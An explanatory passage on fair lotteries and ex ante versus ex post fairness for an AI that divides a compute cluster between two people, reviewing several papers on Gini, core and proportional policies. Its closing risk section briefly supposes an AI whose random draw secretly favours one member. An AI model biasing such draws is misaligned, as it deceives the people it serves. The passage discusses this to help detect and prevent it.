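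The twins' utilities weren't symmetric, so the method seems to tolerate some departure from its assumption. But an error of 41° is large. The "truth" here also came from a language model's guesses about people, and those guesses tend to differ only modestly from person to person. In the original data, two twins' probabilities of preferring a response differed by 10 percentage points on average, far less than we would expect among three people whose jobs will die on Monday.

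### What a developer would have to measure

Aouad and colleagues cite Harsanyi's theorem as the reason for aiming at average utility, but add in a footnote that their utilities apply to outcomes that are certain, whereas his apply to lotteries. The difference matters because the scale of their utilities comes from how consistently people choose. If Ana compares responses carefully and Ben does it while watching television, her utilities will look larger than his even if both have the same amount at stake. To get the utilities in Harsanyi's theorem, a developer would have to ask Ana a question such as whether she prefers the split or a 40% chance of the week.

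The developer would also need to know which choices came from the same person. With only one comparison per person, the developer can't distinguish an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong opposing views. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person can reveal the whole distribution of preferences under fairly mild assumptions about its structure, and asking people to pick the best of three responses can do much the same. The time people take to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel. With two members, the developer can ask each of them many questions, provided the questions are about what is good for them and not about which response is less harmful or better written.

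No amount of this data determines the weights, so the developer has to choose them, along with a scale for each member's utilities. The developer can then test the reward on options left out of the fit. If the reward is a weighted sum, its value for every option should equal the weighted total of the measured utilities, up to a constant. The reward fitted to Ana's and Ben's comparisons fails this test. With a weight of 1.52 for each member, the weighted total matches the reward for the idle cluster and for either member getting the week, but for the split the total is 1.22 and the fitted reward is 1.80.

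Even if the reward passes, the developer would also have to test the trained AI's choices, including its choices between lotteries. The last stage of training uses the reward but also penalizes the AI for departing from the original model, and this penalty can keep the AI from choosing the option with the highest reward.

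## AI policies that give each member a fair chance

Reinforcement learning researchers call the discounted total of a member's rewards over a whole run of decisions a *return*. An AI that acts for Ana and Ben has to track two returns, $G_A$ and $G_B$. A designer who wants them balanced picks a fairness function $W$, such as the product or the generalised Gini, and then has to decide when to apply it:

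$$W\big(E[G_A],\,E[G_B]\big) \qquad\text{or}\qquad E\big[W(G_A,\,G_B)\big]$$

The first formula is a fair-chance objective and measures fairness ex ante. The second measures fairness ex post because it scores every possible run separately before averaging. The two may differ by a single line of code in a training program, but with the product as $W$ they ranked the coin toss and the split in opposite orders.

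Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Ex-ante versus Ex-post*, compare the two orders in choosing a site for a facility, where the aim is to keep the largest distance from any person to the site small. Suppose one person lives at −1 on a line and another at 1. If a fair coin decides which of them gets the facility at their location, each ends up at a distance of 0 or 2, so the largest expected distance is 1, the same as at the midpoint. But one of them always ends up 2 away, so the expected largest distance is 2.

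The lottery has the advantage over the midpoint that lying about where you live can't lower your expected cost. If the planner builds halfway between the reported locations, the person at 1 can claim to live at 3 and get the facility at their door. Barak and Talgam-Cohen's method for a line instead picks the leftmost or rightmost reported location with equal chances, so everyone who lives between the two ends has an expected cost of half the distance between them. This is optimal when judged ex ante, but when judged ex post, no truthful method on a line can guarantee less than 1.5 times the best possible cost. The advantage shrinks in a plane and disappears when locations have many dimensions, where no truthful method does noticeably better on either measure than always building at one fixed person's door.

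### Why a weighted sum never needs a coin

Suppose a stochastic policy starts by picking one of several deterministic policies, taking policy $k$ with probability $p_k$. If policy $k$ gives Ana an expected return of $a_k$ and Ben $b_k$, a weighted sum scores the mixture at

$$\sum_k p_k\,(w_A a_k + w_B b_k) \;\le\; \max_k\,(w_A a_k + w_B b_k)$$

because an average can't exceed the largest number in it. In a standard problem with finitely many states and actions, a policy that randomises at every step has the same expected returns as some mixture of this kind. So an AI that maximises a weighted sum can always find a deterministic policy that is at least as good as any lottery.

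A fair-chance objective applies a curved function to the members' average utilities, so a mixture of policies can score higher than any policy in it, as the coin toss did under the Gini objective. If the split were worth 0.7 to each member, a deterministic policy would again be best.

*Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) proves that some stochastic policy has at least as high a Gini score as the best deterministic one. This holds for any objective, because a deterministic policy is a stochastic policy with probabilities of 0 and 1. The cluster example shows that the stochastic policy's score can be strictly higher.

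They also argue that a designer looking for the best Gini policy only needs to search the policies that are best for some weighted sum. In the cluster example, this works only if the search includes lotteries. A search limited to deterministic policies would find Ana's week and Ben's week but miss the split, which never maximises a weighted sum but has a higher Gini score than either.

### Training generalised-Gini policies

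Siddique and colleagues start from Envelope, a method that trains one neural network to handle every possible set of weights. Their first version chooses actions by Gini score instead of weighted sum. The second also gives the network a running total of what each objective has received, and the third adds random choice of actions.

One of their examples shows why the running total matters. The first objective has received 10 and the second nothing, and the AI can now give 10 to the second or 5 to each. The Gini weights are 0.8 for the lower reward and 0.2 for the higher. An AI that counts only future rewards scores these options 2 and 5, so it gives 5 to each. An AI that also counts past rewards compares totals of (10, 10) and (15, 5), which score 10 and 7, so it gives 10 to the second objective.

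Siddique and colleagues tested the three versions in three simulations, which involved protecting sea otters and the abalone they eat, collecting gold, gems and stones on a five-by-five grid, and advertising seven products. The new versions had the highest Gini scores in every simulation. The table gives *hypervolume*, which measures how wide a range of good trade-offs a method finds. PCN and GPI-LS are existing methods that, like Envelope, learn many policies at once.

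| Method | Species (×10⁴) | Resources (×10⁵) | Advertising (×10⁹) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCN | 1.81 ± 0.14 | 11.69 ± 0.90 | 10.17 ± 0.22 |
| GPI-LS | 2.82 ± 0.03 | 7.33 ± 0.19 | 10.44 ± 0.86 |
| Envelope | 2.35 ± 0.18 | 17.51 ± 3.73 | 10.55 ± 1.96 |
| Gini | 2.22 ± 0.19 | 16.92 ± 1.63 | 10.45 ± 2.40 |
| Gini with running total | 2.34 ± 0.07 | 20.38 ± 1.49 | 10.51 ± 2.42 |
| Gini with running total and random choice | 2.91 ± 0.20 | 24.40 ± 2.22 | 10.62 ± 2.45 |

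The gain in resource gathering looks reliable. For the species, the best version's result is within the margin of error of GPI-LS's, and the differences in advertising are much smaller than the variation between runs.

It is less clear that the randomness helped for the reason the theory gives. The published training rule for the third version multiplies each action's estimated returns by the action's probability, applies the Gini function to each result, and adds up the scores. Halving everyone's returns halves the Gini score, so the rule is equivalent to averaging the actions' scores, which is the ex post order and gives a coin toss no advantage. In the cluster example, with Gini weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the toss would score 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3, the same as Ana's week. A designer who wants a fair-chance objective should give the trained system a one-off choice like this and see whether it tosses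 a coin.

### When randomising widens the trade-offs

In *First-See-Then-Design*, Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026) ask when randomness improves the trade-off between a decision-maker's interests and fairness to the people affected. In one case, a bank estimates each applicant's chance of repaying. A deterministic policy approves everyone above a threshold, while a stochastic policy approves applicants with a probability that rises smoothly around that threshold.

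Gupta and colleagues calculate fairness from each social group's expected utility, so they use the ex ante order. Randomising between two policies gives expected utilities on the straight line between those of the two policies. It therefore helps where the curve of best deterministic trade-offs dips below a straight line between two of its points.

They tried two measures of fairness on two synthetic datasets and three real ones. The egalitarian measure is the gap between the groups' utilities, and the Rawlsian one is the utility of the worst-off group. They scored each type of policy by the share of an ideal range of trade-offs that it covered. On held-out data, with the same rule for every group, randomising had these effects:

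| Dataset | Gap between groups | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic credit | 0.26 → 0.48 | 0.84 → 0.84 |
| Synthetic hiring | 0.25 → 0.47 | 0.82 → 0.82 |
| German Credit | 0.29 → 0.31 | 0.80 → 0.80 |
| Home Credit | 0.01 → 0.30 | 0.85 → 0.85 |
| Sepsis patients | 0.16 → 0.16 | 0.89 → 0.91 |

This fits the theory of Gupta and colleagues, who predict that randomising reduces the gap when the decision-maker gains much more from a correct approval than it loses from a wrong one. For randomising to help the worst-off group, the decision-maker's interests must also conflict with those of at least one group.

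The large gains are less relevant to a committee than they look. An AI that minimized only the gap between Ana and Ben would leave the cluster idle, because that reduces the gap to zero. The worst-off measure doesn't have this flaw, but it hardly improved, probably because each group contains many applicants and a threshold already divides approvals between the groups without randomness. Ana and Ben, by contrast, are competing for a single week, and a coin toss raises the lower of their expected utilities from 0.4 under the split to 0.5.

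### Giving each coalition its share

Another way to make a lottery fair is to treat probability as something members own. Ana and Ben each make up half the committee, so each controls half the probability. A lottery is in the *ex ante core* if no coalition would do better by taking its share of the probability and using it as it liked. In Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, a coalition $S$ of an $n$-member committee can reject lottery $p$ if there is another lottery $p'$ with

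$$\frac{|S|}{n}\,u_i(p') \ge u_i(p)$$

for everyone in $S$, and strictly more for at least one of them. Ben rejects giving Ana the week, because half the probability of his own week is worth 0.5 to him and he now has 0. Either member rejects the split for the same reason, since 0.5 beats 0.4. Nobody can reject the coin toss. If the split is worth 0.7 to each, though, the two of them together reject the toss in favour of splitting.

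The lottery that maximises the product of expected utilities is always in the core, provided it leaves nobody with zero. Let $p$ be that lottery. Moving a little probability from $p$ to any $p'$ can't raise the product, which requires

$$\sum_i \frac{u_i(p')}{u_i(p)} \le n$$

If a coalition $S$ could reject $p$, the ratio for each of its members would be at least $n/|S|$, and higher for at least one. The coalition's ratios would then add up to more than $n$, which is impossible.

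Blair and Larson use a core lottery to write statements for people who disagree. They prompt a language model with each person's opinion and take the probability the model gives a statement as that person's utility for the statement. They find the core lottery over whole statements, then calculate the probability of each next word so that each finished statement appears with its probability in the lottery.

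They checked the method on a toy problem with three possible words at each of four steps. As the simulated members became more polarised, coalitions had more to gain by rejecting a utilitarian choice or a uniform lottery, but they could never gain by rejecting the core lottery. This confirms the mathematics but doesn't show that real people would accept the result. When Blair and Larson compared the model's probabilities with 42 people's ratings of statements about abortion, the correlation was fairly low.

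There are also too many possible statements to list, so the method has to work with a shortlist. The guarantee then covers only coalitions that would choose from the same shortlist, and if the shortlist omits a statement that everyone likes, the loss can be arbitrarily large. Most groups want a single statement, for which there is no core guarantee. Blair and Larson recommend using the output as material for discussion, not as a binding decision.

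### Probability in proportion to support

If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% another, ordinary reward training, if fully optimized, produces an AI that always gives the first. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) want the AI to choose each option with a probability that follows the share of people who rank it first. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey's random draw of a member would achieve this exactly, but pairwise comparisons don't reveal everyone's first choice.

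Head-to-head results do put an upper limit on an option's share of first choices. Everyone who ranks an option first prefers it to every rival, so that share can't exceed the option's lowest share in any head-to-head comparison. Kim and colleagues set each option's probability in proportion to its limit. With two options, this gives exactly 51% and 49%.

Suppose the cluster has three options. Ana ranks her week first, the split second and Ben's week last, and Ben does the reverse. Every head-to-head comparison is a tie, so Kim and colleagues' rule gives each option a one-third chance, which is odd because nobody ranks the split first. Each member's own week gets only two thirds of the one-half probability its support warrants. Kim and colleagues prove that, with $M$ options, no method based on pairwise comparisons can guarantee every group more than $2/M$ of the probability its support warrants.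 For three options that limit is also two thirds, so their rule does as well as possible here, but for twenty options the limit is only a tenth.

On 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the rule gave every film at least 49% of its proportional probability, while ordinary reward training gave some people's first choices no chance. But people preferred the rule's film to a randomly chosen one only about 60% of the time, compared with 78% under reward training. The results were weaker for a small language model. When people differed over how expert the answers should be, the model gave each group at least 14% of its proportional share, compared with 13% under a standard training method. When they differed over style, the figures were 50% and 38%. GPT-4.1 supplied the comparisons and classified the answers, which made these figures noisy.

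A *maximal lottery*, which Fishburn studied in 1984, randomises for a different reason. It is a lottery that no other lottery beats in a majority comparison: if we draw one option from each and ask a random member which they prefer, the maximal lottery's option wins at least half the time. Suppose three members rank the morning, afternoon and night slots in these orders:

- morning, afternoon, night
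- afternoon, night, morning
- night, morning, afternoon

Each slot loses to another by two votes to one, so the maximal lottery gives each a one-third chance. But when one option beats all the others, the lottery always picks it, even at 51 to 49. Maximal lotteries are therefore useful for breaking majority cycles, but they don't give Ben a turn. They can also lower an option's chance when people start to like it more. Kim and colleagues show that Nash learning from human feedback, which trains an AI by having policies compete for people's preferences, produces a maximal lottery. On the film data, Nash learning was nearly as popular as reward training and equally disproportionate.

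### A fixed rule that shares influence over time

Some committees want to agree on a scoring rule once and then apply it to every batch of jobs. Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, study rules that rank items by a weighted sum of their features. They call a rule proportional if a group that makes up 40% of the population agrees with the ranking on at least 40% of pairs of items.

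If 60% of members want long jobs first and 40% want short jobs first, averaging everyone's weights puts long jobs first every time, so the minority's preference is never followed. Baharav and colleagues instead treat each person's weights as a direction in space and choose the direction with the smallest average squared angle to everyone's. In this example, the chosen direction is 72° from the majority's and 108° from the minority's. If jobs vary equally in every direction, the share of pairs that two directions rank differently is the angle between them divided by 180°. The chosen direction therefore agrees with the majority on 60% of pairs and with the minority on 40%.

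The rule does this without a coin toss by ranking jobs mostly by a feature neither side cares about, such as the age of their files. This makes the rule repeatable and easy to inspect, but a member who learns which feature is used may be able to change its value.

Baharav and colleagues prove that this *angular mean* is always proportional in the long run under the same assumption about how items vary. No fixed rule of this kind can be proportional within every batch, but the shortfall shrinks as batches grow. The two standards again differ in the order of their steps. The long-run standard averages each group's satisfaction and then takes the lowest average, while the batch standard takes the lowest group's satisfaction in each batch and then averages across batches.

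Baharav and colleagues tested the rules on real people's weights for kidney allocation, food donation and self-driving car dilemmas. Every rule was easily proportional because people mostly agreed. They then kept only the two features that divided people most. In the kidney data, the average gave the least satisfied person 0.3 times their entitlement, and the angular mean gave 3.3 times. A more flexible rule that readjusts people's influence within each batch reached 76 times. With 404 people, an equal entitlement is only about a quarter of a percent, so the angular mean still agreed with the least satisfied person on fewer than 1% of pairs. Proportionality guarantees much more in a committee of two, where an equal entitlement is half.

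### Taking turns or tosses

Over a year of weekly decisions, Ana and Ben each get an expected 26 weeks, whether they alternate or toss a coin every week. If a week is always worth 1 and they don't discount the future, an objective that scores expected returns ranks the two methods equally.

With weekly coin tosses, the less lucky member gets about 23 weeks on average, and there is roughly a 13% chance that someone gets 20 or fewer, while alternation guarantees each member 26. So when utilities add up across weeks, taking turns is as good ex ante and better ex post, and a designer doesn't need to settle which order is right. The choice of order matters most for a single decision, where the loser of a toss gets nothing.

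Alternation still leaves the question of who goes first. If both members discount by 10% a week and alternate forever, the member who goes first gets about 5.3 discounted weeks and the other gets 4.7. One coin toss at the start can settle the order. A schedule also works badly when needs vary, since Ana's turn may come when she has nothing to run. The running total that Siddique and colleagues use can handle this better, because it tracks what each member has gained and not just whose turn it is. Coin tosses make more sense when nobody knows whether the choice will come up again, or when members could time their requests to exploit a schedule.

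### What can go wrong in use

Asking a language model to name a winner at random doesn't guarantee even odds, and Ben may have no way to tell a fair draw from favouritism. If the AI's coin secretly gave Ana a 60% chance, a standard statistical test on a year of weekly draws would detect the bias only about one time in four. A draw that nobody outside the system can reproduce is a warning sign. One remedy is for Ana, Ben and the AI each to commit to a secret number before anyone reveals theirs. Ana wins if the total is even, and Ben wins if it is odd. As long as one of the three picks at random and everyone has to reveal their number, the others can't influence the result.

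A random draw doesn't give each member a fair chance if someone can rerun it until they like the result. An administrator who favours Ana and may rerun the draw twice can raise her chance from 50% to 87.5%. Reruns would show up as more draws than decisions, or as gaps in the numbering of the draws. The log therefore has to record every draw, including cancelled ones, and the committee should agree in advance what justifies a rerun.

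The AI can also redraw by mistake if it has no record of past draws. After a restart, it may toss again for a week that Ana has already won (see "Consistency over time under a fair-chance objective"). The signs are two winners for the same week, or an AI that can't report when Ben last had his chance. A related fault is drawing at every step instead of once per decision. If the AI tosses every hour, it keeps swapping Ana's job for Ben's and may finish neither, so the cluster looks busy while the number of unfinished jobs grows.

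Randomising over unsafe options is more dangerous. If 1% of users want an answer that would help someone do serious harm, a proportional policy gives it about 1% of the time. There is more than a one-in-three chance that a hundred test runs would include no such answer, but a million uses would produce about 10,000. Designers should remove unacceptable options before the draw and check every option with a nonzero probability, not just a sample of results. Irreversible choices need similar care, because no later turn can make up for a deleted file. Gupta and colleagues suggest using randomness only when the prediction is uncertain, and say that institutions have to justify and audit its use.

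Finally, members can misstate their claims, and the most useful lie depends on the objective. Suppose the week is worth 1 to Ana and 0.8 to Ben. Under the quadratic objective with $\theta$ at 0.5, Ben raises his chance from 38% to 50% by claiming that the week is worth 1 to him too. Under the Gini objective, he raises it from 56% to 67% by claiming that the week is worth only 0.5 to him, because the AI compensates for the lower value with a higher chance. Under the product, neither lie changes his chance.

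Under Kim and colleagues' rule, Ben can pretend to prefer Ana's week to the split. The rule then never picks the split, and the chance of his own week rises from a third to a half. Their theorem limits this kind of gain, so a group that makes up half the population can never raise its favourite's chance above 75%. A committee can look for such lies by comparing what members report with what they do. For example, if Ben says he would rather Ana had the whole week than share it, the AI can offer him that choice.
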